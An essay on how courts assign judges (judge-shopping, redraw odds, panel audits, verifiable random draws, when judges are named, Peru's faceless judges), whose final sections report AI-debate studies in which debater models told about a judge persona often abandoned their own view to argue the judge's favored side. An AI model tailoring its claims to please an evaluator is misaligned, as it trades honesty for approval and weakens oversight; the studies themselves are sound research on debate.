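The strongest fact in the lawyers' favor is that *Ladinsky* was assigned to Burke without a random draw or a real explanation. They testified that they refiled to get a randomly assigned judge. But *Walker* had been randomly assigned to Burke, and one of the two cases had to move for a single judge to hear both. The lawyers also compared Burke with Axon on the call where they discussed dismissal, which counts against them.

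Burke also overstates his case in places. He writes that a judge-shopping lawyer assumes a judge's "complete infidelity to his or her oath". Yet he accepts in the same order that judges differ in their beliefs and experience, and a lawyer can reasonably expect an honest judge to read the law unfavorably. His later ruling for the plaintiffs does not show that they were unreasonable to expect a loss, because a judge who seems likely to rule against a party may still rule for it.

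At the last hearing, Eagan suggested that courts facing repeated dismissals would adopt local rules against them. When Burke asked, she conceded that a local rule could not override Rule 41. It doesn't have to, because a court can let a plaintiff dismiss freely and still send the refiled case to the original judge, as Huffaker did in a day. That removed the benefit of refiling and required no inquiry into motives, whereas the investigation of the lawyers took almost three years.

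### What redraws are worth

If a favorable judge comes up with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent draws produces one is

1 − (1−p)^k

because (1−p)^k is the chance that every draw fails. The table gives the result for a judge with an 11% share, for a judge at the 25% cap proposed in Congress, and for a plaintiff who would accept anyone except one judge out of eight.

| Number of draws | One judge with an 11% share | One judge with a 25% share | Any judge but one of eight |
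|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 25% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 21% | 44% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 44% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 69% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Redraws are therefore most useful for avoiding a judge, which is mostly what the Ladinsky team was trying to do. A plaintiff who wants a particular judge who has an 11% chance of being drawn needs about nine draws on average, but one who wants to avoid one judge out of eight will usually succeed on the first attempt.

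A plaintiff can also file several copies of a suit at once and keep the one assigned to a preferred judge. In *In re Fieger*, a lawyer filed thirteen materially similar suits and dismissed all but one, and an appeals court upheld sanctions. In *Murray v. Sevier*, the plaintiffs' counsel filed six and dropped the five that did not go to the preferred judge. If each copy has an 11% chance of reaching the preferred judge, six copies give a 50% chance of success and thirteen give 78%. But a clerk or an opponent can easily spot the copies because they are on the same court's docket at the same time. Burke's order also cites a Florida case in which lawyers refiled 106 suits that the first judge had dismissed for lack of standing and drew a different judge.

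Rule 41 limits how many times an individual plaintiff can redraw. A second voluntary dismissal of the same claim normally counts as a loss on the merits, so the plaintiff gets two draws this way. If a judge receives 11% of cases, two draws give a 21% chance of getting that judge. Advocacy groups can often find a new plaintiff with no earlier dismissals, so a court that checks only the parties' names will miss many refiled cases.

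A rule that returns refiled cases to their first judge works well even if the court catches only most of them. Suppose it catches a fraction d. Each later attempt then produces the favorable judge with probability (1−d)p, and the chance of success over k attempts becomes

1 − (1−p)(1 − (1−d)p)^(k−1)

If a litigant has an 11% chance of drawing the judge they want and the court catches 90% of repeat attempts, five attempts succeed 15% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 11% chance from a single honest draw. If the court catches none, five attempts succeed 44% of the time.

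### Forcing a judge to step aside

A defendant can't dismiss a suit and file it again, but it can try to get a new judge by forcing the current one to recuse. One way is to hire a lawyer with a close personal connection to the judge. In *BellSouth*, the trial court found that the company had done this and disqualified the lawyer. The Eleventh Circuit let the order stand. The Fifth Circuit had ruled in *McCuin v. Texas Power & Light* in 1983 that a lawyer may not join a case mainly to force the judge's recusal.

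Hiring a lawyer to force a judge off a case gains nothing if the court removes the lawyer instead. But the court must then decide why the client hired that lawyer, and some clients will have had an innocent reason. This is easier to decide if the lawyer joined after the draw, because the client already knew which judge the appointment would remove.

Some litigants try cruder ways to get a new judge, such as suing the current one or leaving threatening messages. In *United States v. Holland*, an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to stay on a case after the defendant had threatened him by phone. If threats worked, a defendant could keep making them until he got a judge he liked. Courts still cannot refuse every request for a new judge, because a judge who really is biased should step aside.

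### Bias from those who run the draw

In the early 1960s, when the Fifth Circuit was deciding whether southern states had to carry out school desegregation, Judge Ben Cameron accused Chief Judge Elbert Tuttle of packing panels in civil rights cases. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* reports that scholars have since confirmed the charge, and that Tuttle arranged for at least two liberal judges to sit on each panel. The evidence is less clear, however, because some judges, including Cameron, preferred not to sit with certain colleagues, which narrowed the possible combinations. Some of the suspicious totals also counted repeated hearings of one case as separate panels.

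Appeals courts now describe their panels as random, but they often pursue other aims when forming them. The Seventh Circuit's handbook, quoted in Verdict's *The Mystery of Case Assignment in the Ninth Circuit* (2014), states that assignment is random and that each judge will sit about equally often with every colleague. Purely random panels would not produce that balance over a single term, so the court must adjust them.

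*Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Levy and Chilton, 2015) tested whether these courts assign judges to panels at random. It compared the panels of all twelve regional appeals courts from September 2008 to August 2013 with panels that a computer program generated at random. In several courts, the ideological mix of the real panels did not fall well within the range of the simulated ones, as it should if the court draws at random. The Ninth Circuit was one of these courts, according to *A Curious Panel Selection Procedure*, published by EPPC, a conservative policy institute.

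The statistical evidence was not overwhelming. A draft from November 2014 put the chance that such a pattern would arise by luck at less than 5%. If 144 tests each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, the probability of 21 or more is 5.07%. The difference is trivial, but the calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and tests that involve the same judges and panels usually aren't.

A panel can be nonrandom without anyone having rigged it. Mondaq's *How Are Appellate Panels Selected* lists ordinary reasons for adjusting panels. Courts try to avoid giving a judge too many sittings in a short period or none for months, they have to work around recusals, and they often send a case back to the panel that heard it before. For a follow-up study, *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2017), Levy interviewed 35 judges and administrators in five circuits. She concluded that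 strictly random panels are a myth and that courts can have good reasons to depart from randomness. But an innocent adjustment can look the same from outside as rigging, so courts should publish their reasons for adjusting panels.

EPPC suspects that scheduling does not fully explain how the Ninth Circuit assigned a 2010 appeal over California's ban on same-sex marriage. The case went to a panel headed by Judge Stephen Reinhardt, a liberal, although the court's usual practice apparently pointed to a different panel. This does not prove that anyone steered the case. EPPC's criticism of the procedure is sounder. It argues that a court should form panels and assign cases to them in separate steps. Someone who assigns cases without knowing who sits on each panel cannot steer a case to a particular judge.

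A court can also weaken an honest draw by keeping the pool very small. In 2016 the bankruptcy court in Houston began sending large, complex corporate cases to just two of its judges, David Jones and Marvin Isgur. Each had about a 50% chance of getting a given case, and a company that liked both was certain to get a judge it wanted. Houston soon became one of the country's leading courts for large bankruptcies. Jones resigned in October 2023 after acknowledging a relationship with a lawyer whose firm had regularly appeared in his court. With ten equally weighted judges in the pool, he would have received one large case in ten instead of one in two, though a better draw would not have revealed the relationship.

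### Who controls the software, and what Germany does instead

Poland has assigned judges in its ordinary courts through a national computer system since 2018. The Justice Ministry runs the system, and the justice minister has also been the country's chief prosecutor, so the head of the prosecution oversaw the software that chose the judge in criminal cases. The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm, civil society groups sued, and Poland's Supreme Administrative Court eventually ruled that it was public information. Critics had a good complaint even without proof of tampering, because defendants could not check that the system was fair until the ministry disclosed how it worked.

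Germany mostly assigns cases by fixed rules instead of a random draw. Under Article 101 of its constitution, no one may be removed from the jurisdiction of their "lawful judge", the judge whom general rules already designate when the case arrives. Before each year, an elected committee of judges in each court adopts a plan that allocates cases by abstract criteria, such as the subject, the first letter of a defendant's surname or the order of arrival. The committee can change the plan during the year only for reasons such as overwork or a judge's long absence. In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court extended the principle to panels that have more judges than seats, so the presiding judge can't choose who sits on each case.

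A German litigant can bring a constitutional complaint over a departure from the plan, although the court usually intervenes only if the departure was arbitrary. An American litigant has no comparable right to a random judge.

The German system leaves officials very little discretion, but it makes the judge easier to predict. A plaintiff who can sue either of two companies may be able to pick the judge by choosing which company to name first, and one who knows that cases rotate among judges in order of arrival can time the filing. Parties can't predict a random draw, but they have to trust whoever runs it. The two approaches work well together, with fixed rules deciding who is eligible, what weight each judge has and when a case goes back to an earlier judge, and a random draw deciding the rest.

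### Published rules and logged draws

Published rules let an outsider notice when a court departs from them. The Alabama lawyers misread two courts' procedures, partly because the Middle District had no local rule on related cases. They also became suspicious when Judge Axon transferred the case, and a brief explanation that she had a criminal trial to preside over might have reassured them. The BOASBERG Act would require courts to explain such reassignments publicly.

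The log of a draw should include the eligible judges, their weights, the time, the result and any later transfer. It also needs to include draws the clerk cancelled. An official who can run the software privately and keep only the result they like has the same advantage as a plaintiff who files many copies, and the same formula applies. With five hidden attempts, an official would have a 44% chance of getting a case to a judge with an 11% share, and the log would show one ordinary-looking draw.

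### Testing the results

Suppose ten judges should each receive 10% of a court's cases, and Judge A gets 18 of the last 100. If the draws are independent and fair, the chance that Judge A gets 18 or more is about 1%. That would be a good reason to ask questions if someone had suspected Judge A beforehand. If they singled out Judge A only for having the highest total, the result is much less remarkable, because the chance that at least one of the ten judges reaches 18 is close to 10%.

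A test of the whole court could miss the problem. The chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected for every judge. If one judge received 18 of 100 cases and the other nine received 8, 9, 10, 9, 10, 8, 9, 10 and 9, the total is 76/10, or 7.6. Random draws among ten judges average 9, and a result normally has to exceed 16.9 to be significant at the 5% level. Because the same 100 cases can look suspicious in a test of one judge and normal in a test of the whole court, an auditor should choose the test before seeing the data.

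The choice of which cases to analyze also matters. Wiggin and Dana describe how a coalition that had lost a same-sex marriage case in the Ninth Circuit used a statistical analysis of earlier panels to ask for a rehearing. A losing party has a reason to look for a pattern, and it can usually find some group of past cases in which the judges it dislikes appear too often. A regular audit with fixed categories would be more convincing.

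A good statistical audit can reveal repeated interference, but it will miss rare interference. If an official steers one important case a year to Judge A, the judge might get 11 cases out of 100 instead of the expected 10. Random assignment alone would give a judge 11 or more about 42% of the time. Catching a single rigged draw requires a way to check that draw.

### Randomness that outsiders can check

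A court could take its random numbers from a source it doesn't control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, has run a public beacon that publishes a new random number every minute. A draw could work like this:

1. The court publishes the eligible judges, their order on the list, their weights and the formula for turning a number into a name.
2. The filing system automatically stamps each new case with a number and a time.
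3. The software waits for the first beacon number published at least ten minutes after that time.
4. It combines the beacon number with the case number and converts the result into a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the name.

For a patent suit in Dallas, the total weight is 65. If the fraction is 0.40, the software multiplies it by 65 and gets 26. The first judge on the list covers 0 to 12, the second 12 to 24 and the third 24 to 36, so the third judge gets the case. Including the case number keeps two suits filed in the same minute from automatically going to the same judge.

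Neither the plaintiff nor the clerk can know the beacon number when the case arrives, and neither can rerun the draw unnoticed. The beacon's operator might still see the number early or tamper with it, so a cautious court could combine beacons run by different organizations. The court would also need the related-case and refiling rules, because a plaintiff who files thirteen copies of a case gets thirteen draws, even if each draw can be verified.

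With this design, everyone can work out the judge's name as soon as the beacon number appears. A court that wanted to keep the name private for a while could add a secret number. Before the beacon number came out, the court would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret, which hides the number but makes any later change detectable. It would then use both numbers to draw the judge, and publish the secret once the name could be public.

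## Keeping judges' names secret until late

A court that assigns judges at random still has to decide when to tell the parties the judges' names. In Dallas, the parties learn the judge's name soon after the clerk draws it. Some appeals courts choose their judges well ahead but keep the names secret until the lawyers arrive to argue. Random assignment stops a party from choosing its judge, and secrecy also limits what the party can do in response to the name, such as rewriting its arguments or dropping the case.

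Keeping judges' names secret can't replace assigning judges at random. If the court in Amarillo stopped announcing who would hear a new case, lawyers would still know it was Judge Kacsmaryk. Secrecy can also protect an official who steers cases, because outsiders learn the judges' names too late to question how the official chose them.

### When the appeals courts name their judges

A federal trial judge usually handles a case from start to finish, so the parties find out early who it is. In an appeal, the parties file written briefs, and in many cases their lawyers then argue before a panel of three judges. Each of the 13 federal appeals courts decides for itself when to name the panel. The law firm Carlton Fields compiled their practices from the courts' rules and calendars in *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*:

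| When the court names the panel | Courts |
|---|---|
| About a month ahead | Eighth Circuit, D.C. Circuit |
| Two to three weeks ahead | Third, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits |
| About a week ahead | First, Second, Fifth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits |
| On the day of argument | Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits |

The D.C. Circuit posts its judges' names on its website, usually 30 days before argument and never sooner, according to its *Handbook of Practice and Internal Procedures* (2025). The Federal Circuit's *Daily Schedule* lists them one hour before the session starts. The Fourth Circuit withheld them until the morning of argument, according to a copy of its *Oral Argument Calendar* archived in January 2019. In *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition* (2013), a lawyer about to argue there gave the time as 8:30 a.m.

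These differences matter less than they seem to, because every court now waits until the parties have filed their briefs before naming the judges. J. Robert Brown Jr., a law professor who studied how appeals courts form panels, makes this point in *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, published in The Race to the Bottom. A month's notice lets a lawyer tailor the oral argument to three particular judges, but the main written argument is already finished.

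### The D.C. Circuit's early announcements

The D.C. Circuit used to be the exception. It named the panel within about sixty days of an appeal being filed, before the parties wrote their briefs. In the first part of his article, Brown quotes a 1998 letter in which the chief judge, Harry Edwards, explained the policy. The policy was mainly for the parties' convenience, Edwards wrote, but the judges also thought some litigants might settle to avoid certain panels. He considered it a mistake to predict outcomes from the panel's membership, but said the court was "happy to accommodate those who might thus settle their cases". The judges didn't know whether the policy had produced any extra settlements.

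In *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, Jordan (2007) examined this question for civil appeals. He found some signs that the policy encouraged settlement, but called the effect "far from dramatic". He attributed this partly to what the parties learned from the names and partly to how they responded. Any study of the policy is also limited to one court, the D.C. Circuit. That court hears many challenges to federal agencies, so its settlement rate could differ from other courts' for reasons unrelated to when it named its judges.

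An example shows why the effect might be small. Suppose an appeal is worth $1 million, each side would spend $50,000 on it, and both give the appellant a 50% chance of winning. The appellant will accept anything above $450,000, and the other side will pay up to $550,000. The court then names a panel that both think raises the appellant's chances to 70%. The settlement range becomes $650,000 to $750,000, so the appellant can expect more money, but a settlement is no easier to reach.

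Revealing the judges' names can lead to a settlement when it resolves a disagreement about the appellant's chances. If the appellant had put its chances at 65% and the other side had put them at 45%, the appellant would have wanted at least $600,000 and the other side would have offered at most $500,000. If both move to 60% once they see the panel, any settlement between $550,000 and $650,000 is better for both than continuing the appeal.

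But the two sides may not move closer together. Huang, in *Trial by Preview* (2013), describes experiments by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which students played plaintiffs and defendants. When they received more case materials, their predictions moved further apart and they settled less often. This did not happen when they learned their side only after reading the materials. Huang expects parties to be less biased toward their own side when they know who will decide, because an unknown decision-maker leaves more room for wishful thinking. That is a reason to name judges early to encourage settlement, but Huang adds that early naming makes settlements depend more on one judge's peculiarities.

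Early naming can also bring in appeals that nobody would otherwise have filed. Revesz (2000), in *Litigation and Settlement in the Federal Appellate Courts*, found that the D.C. Circuit's practice created incentives both to settle and to litigate. One incentive is the chance to see the panel before spending much money. Suppose an appeal is worth $200,000 and costs $5,000 to file, $80,000 to brief and $15,000 to argue. Half the possible panels are friendly, giving the appellant an 80% chance of winning, and half are hostile, giving it a 10% chance.

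- If the names come out on the day of argument, the appellant has a 45% chance overall. It would be spending $100,000 for an expected $90,000, so it doesn't appeal.
- If the names come out before the briefs, it can file for $5,000 and continue only with a friendly panel. Continuing is then worth $160,000 − $95,000, or $65,000. Half of that, minus the filing cost, is an expected gain of $27,500, so it appeals.
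- If the names come out 30 days before argument, the appellant has already paid for its briefs. Even with a hostile panel, spending another $15,000 for an expected $20,000 makes sense. The names arrive too late to save it much, so it doesn't appeal in the first place.

Revesz also found that naming judges early makes a divided court look less divided than it is. This could happen if parties settle most often when they draw a panel with strong views, because the court's published decisions would then come mostly from its more moderate panels. Anyone who used those decisions to measure how much the judges disagreed would underestimate it.

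The D.C. Circuit had ended the practice by 2015, and Brown says the court gave no explanation. If early naming produced as few settlements as Jordan's conclusion suggests, the judges had little to lose by ending it.

### Writing for three judges or for the whole court

Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit defends waiting until the day of argument to name the judges. Brown quotes his view that lawyers should prepare "to face the circuit as a whole". Opinions speak for the court, not for the judges who wrote them, so Easterbrook thinks a lawyer shouldn't try to win over a judge by citing that judge's earlier opinion. He admits that many lawyers still do it once they see who is on the bench.

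Naming judges late makes this kind of tailoring risky. A court with twelve judges can form 220 different panels of three. If each panel is equally likely, a brief written to please one judge will miss that judge three times out of four, and it may annoy the judges who do hear the case. But concealing the names does little to prevent tailoring when most of the judges think alike, because the lawyer can still write for the court's typical judge. If nine of the twelve share an outlook, the chance that at least two of them will sit on a given panel is about 87%.

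Some tailoring to the judges is useful. Carlton Fields notes that if a judge took part in a relevant earlier case, a lawyer with advance notice can study that case more closely and discuss it in more depth. In a patent appeal, knowing the judges' backgrounds could help a lawyer decide how much of the technology to explain. 717 Madison Place's *Article suggestion*, a practitioner's post, reports that the Federal Circuit once tried giving longer notice and later went back to naming its judges on the day of argument.

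Brown goes further and thinks courts have little reason to hide the names even before briefing. Lawyers need most of their limited space for arguments that could persuade any panel, he says, so they would add only a little aimed at one judge. If a panel still gets the law wrong, the full court can rehear the case. His first point is reasonable, but it also implies that secrecy does the parties little harm. The second is weaker because full courts rehear very few cases. No court seems to have measured how much late naming changes what lawyers argue, but researchers can test this directly with AI debaters.

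The two sides also disagree about who benefits from secrecy. Trial Ad Notes' *Who's Hearing Your Appeal?* (2006) summarizes a column by Howard Bashman, who argued that advance notice helps lawyers who rarely appear in a circuit. Huang worries that early naming favors insiders, since they know more about each judge. Both can be right because they are discussing different stages of a case. When the briefs are finished and a lawyer has only to prepare for questions, two weeks' notice lets a newcomer read up on the three judges, while a regular already knows all twelve. When the parties are still deciding whether to settle, an insider's private knowledge of one judge could be a large advantage, which an outsider may not be able to match by reading that judge's opinions.

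### Dropping a case after seeing the panel

Learning the judges' names early is especially useful to litigants with many similar cases. A panel's published decision normally binds later panels in the same circuit, so an insurance company, for example, might care more about the precedent than about any single claim. Suppose it has three appeals on the same question, each with a 30% chance of drawing a friendly panel. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the company knows the panels early, it can settle the appeals assigned to hostile panels and take only the one with a friendly panel to a decision. This gives it much the same advantage as redrawing a panel, even though each appeal is assigned only once.

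Naming the panel on the day of argument makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The D.C. Circuit's handbook tells lawyers to report serious settlement talks even after argument, so late settlements evidently happen. In a Ninth Circuit immigration case, a lawyer asked to withdraw his client's appeal shortly after a rough hearing before a larger panel that was reconsidering it. Ernde (2007) reported in *Judges Protest Withdrawal of Immigration Case* that the court's incoming chief judge was unhappy about the request. By then the court had done almost all the work of deciding the case. Courts can limit such withdrawals by requiring permission, as many do once an appeal is under way, but a judge may be reluctant to force a private litigant to continue.

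Some state courts go further and don't assign the trial judge until shortly before trial, so the name can't leak earlier. Huang describes courts where one or more judges handle the early motions and another conducts the trial. Louisiana's Supreme Court urged later random assignment expressly to stop lawyers from exploiting the calendar in a "judge-shopping game". As of 2005, some of New York's busiest courts waited to assign the trial judge until the parties had chosen a jury.

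Late assignment would have made the Alabama lawyers' plan much harder. Their right to dismiss without permission could have run out before they knew who the trial judge was. But they were asking for an urgent order against a new law, and a judge had to decide that request within weeks. Late assignment is better suited to ordinary damages suits, but even there it has a drawback. A review of Minnesota's courts found that judges who kept a case from the beginning were better informed about it and better able to resolve it early.

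### Time to challenge a judge

The strongest objection to naming judges late is that it leaves little time to seek a recusal. Judges are supposed to check for conflicts of interest themselves, but a party may know of a connection that the judge has overlooked. Bashman argued that early notice gives lawyers time to investigate. At the Federal Circuit, a lawyer who suspects a conflict has an hour to confirm it and decide whether to challenge a judge they are about to argue before. If the judge steps aside, the court must find a replacement or postpone the argument after everyone has traveled to it.

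More notice also gives a party time to manufacture a conflict with a judge through its choice of lawyer, as in *BellSouth*. A court could get most of the benefits of both notice and secrecy by naming the panel a week or two before argument and then barring new lawyers whose presence would force a recusal.

Secrecy can also hide changes to the panel. Judges fall ill, discover conflicts or swap dates, and in some courts the departing judge or the chief judge has chosen the replacement. Brown worries that someone could choose a substitute because of the substitute's views on a case already assigned to the panel, and that the parties couldn't tell. He suggests naming the panel before argument and listing every change since the court assigned the case. A court that waited until the morning of argument to name the judges could still publish that list with the names.

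### Judges whose names never come out

In the early 1990s, Colombia and Peru hid the identities of some judges from the people they tried. Drug traffickers and armed groups had murdered many Colombian judges, and Peru was fighting two insurgencies, the Shining Path and the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement. These "faceless judges" often sat behind screens. Both governments wanted to make judges harder to kill, threaten or bribe, whereas the Federal Circuit withholds judges' names to stop lawyers from tailoring their arguments.

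The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which rules on violations of the American Convention on Human Rights, considered Peru's system in *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* in May 1999. Peru had charged four Chilean citizens with treason under a 1992 decree that classed serious acts of terrorism as treason, and a military court had sentenced them to life in prison. According to *Castillo Petruzzi et al v. Peru*, a case summary on Loyola Law School's website, the four were blindfolded and bound to chairs at their trial.

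The judgment describes what happened to two of them, María Concepción Pincheira Sáez and Lautaro Mellado Saavedra. In November 1993 they gave statements before a judge, a clerk and a prosecutor, all faceless, and none of the court's officers signed the record. Their lawyers couldn't speak to them until afterwards. In December the lawyers got 30 minutes with the case file. They saw it again on 5 January 1994 and presented their defense on the 6th. The court sentenced both defendants to life on the 7th.

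The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which brought the case, argued that secret identities and unsigned decisions made it hard for a defendant to know whether a judge was competent and impartial. Peru replied that its constitution allowed military courts to try civilians for treason and terrorism, and that the Convention permitted extraordinary measures in an emergency. According to the judgment's summary of the arguments on this point, Peru did not separately defend anonymity.

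The court ruled against Peru under Article 8(1) of the Convention, which guarantees a hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law. The vote was unanimous, according to a follow-up order that November, *Case of Castillo-Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999). Most of its reasoning concerned the use of military courts:

- Military courts exist to keep discipline in the armed forces, and the defendants were civilians.
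- The armed forces were fighting the insurgents and prosecuting them at the same time.
- A government minister appointed the highest military judges, who in turn controlled their subordinates' promotions.

Anonymity came last, as an additional problem. The defendants could not know who the faceless judges were, so they could not assess their competence. The law made this worse by not allowing the judges to recuse themselves. Even a judge who knew of a serious conflict had to stay on the case, and the defendants could not discover the conflict.

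The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an anonymous judge would make an otherwise fair trial unlawful. The military courts would probably have failed the test even if the defendants had known every judge's name. But the court's objection to anonymity would apply equally to a civilian judge whose name the defendant never learned.

This objection is much weaker against a court that names its judges late. Lawyers who argue at the Federal Circuit see the judges, hear their questions and know who signed the decision. The D.C. Circuit waits longer when a panel rules on a motion, and generally names the judges only when it issues the order. Nobody can tailor a motion to those judges or challenge them beforehand, but once the order is out, the losing side can look for a conflict of interest and ask the court to reconsider, and outsiders can compare the ruling with the judges' other decisions.

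Permanent anonymity rules out all of this. If the Houston bankruptcy judge who resigned in 2023 had ruled anonymously, nobody outside the court could have connected his relationship with a lawyer to his cases.

A country whose judges are in real danger could keep their names from the public and still let an independent court check each one for conflicts before the trial. It could also record the names under seal and release them once the danger had passed. The defendant would have to trust the court's check during the trial, which is a serious loss, but a conflict that the court missed could still be discovered later.

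## What AI debaters do when they know who is judging

Courts that name their judges late expect lawyers to tailor their arguments to the judges, but they can't run the same appeal twice to measure how much knowing the judges matters. Researchers can run the same AI debate with and without a description of the judge. In one such experiment, debaters who read about the judge often chose the side the judge seemed likely to favor over the side they agreed with. In another, telling the debaters about the judge hardly changed how often the judge reached the right answer.

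### The same arguments before different judges

Knowing the judge helps a debater only if judges differ, and on hard questions, competent human judges clearly do reach different conclusions about the same dispute. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, a study of models as legal decision-makers, Suttle and Lillis (2026) collected 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

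Suttle and Lillis had several models write arguments of varying quality for each side, then gave the facts and a selection of arguments to other models acting as judges. Keeping the case the same while changing the advocate let them measure how much a verdict depended on who argued it. They worry that a judge might never change its mind, or might always side with the more skillful advocate. It helps a debater to argue the side a stubborn judge already favors, or to know which arguments work on a pliable one. Earlier research that Suttle and Lillis review found that larger models are harder to persuade, and that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones.

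Models also have opinions from their training that affect how they judge arguments. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were, using 27,756 arguments on subjective, harmful and misleading claims. The models scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A debater who knew those beliefs could win with a weak argument by picking the matching side.

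Verdicts on identical debates also vary between models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself on 100 points about little-known science and technology. One debater defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

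In some runs the researchers also gave the judge a general belief about the topic, which was false half the time. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic airliners never existed, and then read a debate about how American policy treated them in the 1970s. The table shows the share of judges' choices that were correct before and after the debate.

| Judge | With its own beliefs | With assigned beliefs |
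|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

When these judges kept their own beliefs, the best and worst ended 17 points apart. The figures for assigned beliefs are close to chance because they average two very different groups. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 93% of the time if its assigned belief was accurate and 8% of the time if it was false. The debates were the same, so the assigned belief alone made the 85-point difference.

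That probably overstates how stubborn a judge with a sincere belief would be. The prompt told the model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if it heard strong enough reasons, so some judges may have just been playing the part. Models also differed in how well debate corrected them. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when it had a false belief, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%.

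### Choosing a side to please the judge

The same team had tested disclosure a year earlier, on questions without an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. They asked four models for their view of each question several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent.

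They then told each model that its goal was to convince the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. One version of the prompt included a judge persona written to conflict with the model's own view. A model that put duty above revenge, for instance, might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The other version gave no information about the judge.

The models rarely abandoned their own view when they were given no judge persona. They did so far more often when the persona was hostile to that view, in both debate and consultancy. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), though the p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Carro and colleagues conclude that the models tended to prefer the judge's side to their own.

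The effect of having an opponent varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, switched more often in debate, which is closer to what the researchers had expected.

Switching is a sensible response to an instruction to win. These debaters were given a judge and looked for a claim that judge would like, which is the reverse of what a plaintiff does when shopping for a judge in Amarillo. A vivid description of the opposite view might cause some switching by itself, so it would have been useful to include personas unrelated to the question. The description alone seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the prompt asked the models to persuade that particular judge.

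It is unclear whether switching would have won more debates, because the vindictive judge described to the debaters did not exist. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided the debates. It never received the persona and was instructed to stay analytical and objective.

Switching was probably a mistake with this neutral judge. Carro and colleagues measured how persuasive each model was when it argued for and against its own beliefs, using separate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. All four models did better when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

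Another explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters. Models from the large AI companies may share many moral opinions, in which case a debater's own side would often have been the judge's side too. Two other results in the paper fit this explanation:

- In repeated debates on the same question, with both debaters writing at the same time, the judge chose its more frequent answer 84.5% of the time on average, over 24 verdicts. A judge tossing a coin would average about 58% on this measure, because random verdicts rarely split exactly evenly.
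- GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model without knowing what the model believed. It rated the arguments *against* the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

The side that lost more often had the arguments that GPT-5 rated better. We would expect this if the judge's opinions mattered more than the quality of the debating. It isn't conclusive, since some of the dilemmas were easy. One was whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, and a good judge should answer that the same way every time.

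The experiment also suggests a problem for the 2018 version of debate, in which each debater picks its own answer. Carro and colleagues let one debater choose and gave its opponent the other side, so the two always disagreed. If both could choose freely and both knew who was judging, they might both pick the judge's favorite answer, and the judge would hear no case against it.

### Telling debaters about the judge of a factual claim

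In June 2025, a different group of researchers tested disclosure on questions with known answers. They used claims about COVID-19 that people's existing beliefs might lead them to accept or reject, such as the claim that infected people without symptoms may carry as much of the virus as those with symptoms. The researchers assigned one debater to argue that the claim was true and the other to argue that it was false. Both could cite from a pool of reliable and unreliable sources, and the judge had to rely on their accounts of those sources.

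In the disclosure test, GPT-4o judged the debates using a persona taken from a real survey respondent. The persona included the respondent's age, religion, education, politics and answers to 13 questions about the pandemic. The debaters, also GPT-4o, could read it in one condition but not in the other.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |
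| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |

Accuracy was 1.2 points higher when the debaters knew the persona, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each condition had 448 debates, as the human part of the experiment did, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about four points to a gain of nearly seven. Telling the debaters the persona probably did not greatly reduce accuracy here, but a small loss is possible.

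Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gap was largest for Qwen, at 19 points, which put its accuracy in consultancy at about 52%. One would also expect tailoring to be most dangerous in consultancy, because there is no opponent to point out when a consultant is playing on the judge's beliefs. Consultants who knew the persona were told to use it to their advantage, and that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

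It is unclear how far these results apply to real people, because the personas did not make GPT-4o judge much like the respondents. After debates, GPT-4o with a persona agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o without one (67.9%). The persona judges were also seven or eight percentage points more accurate than the human judges. An argument that would sway a real vaccine skeptic might fail on a model playing one, or the reverse.

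### How people judged the COVID-19 claims

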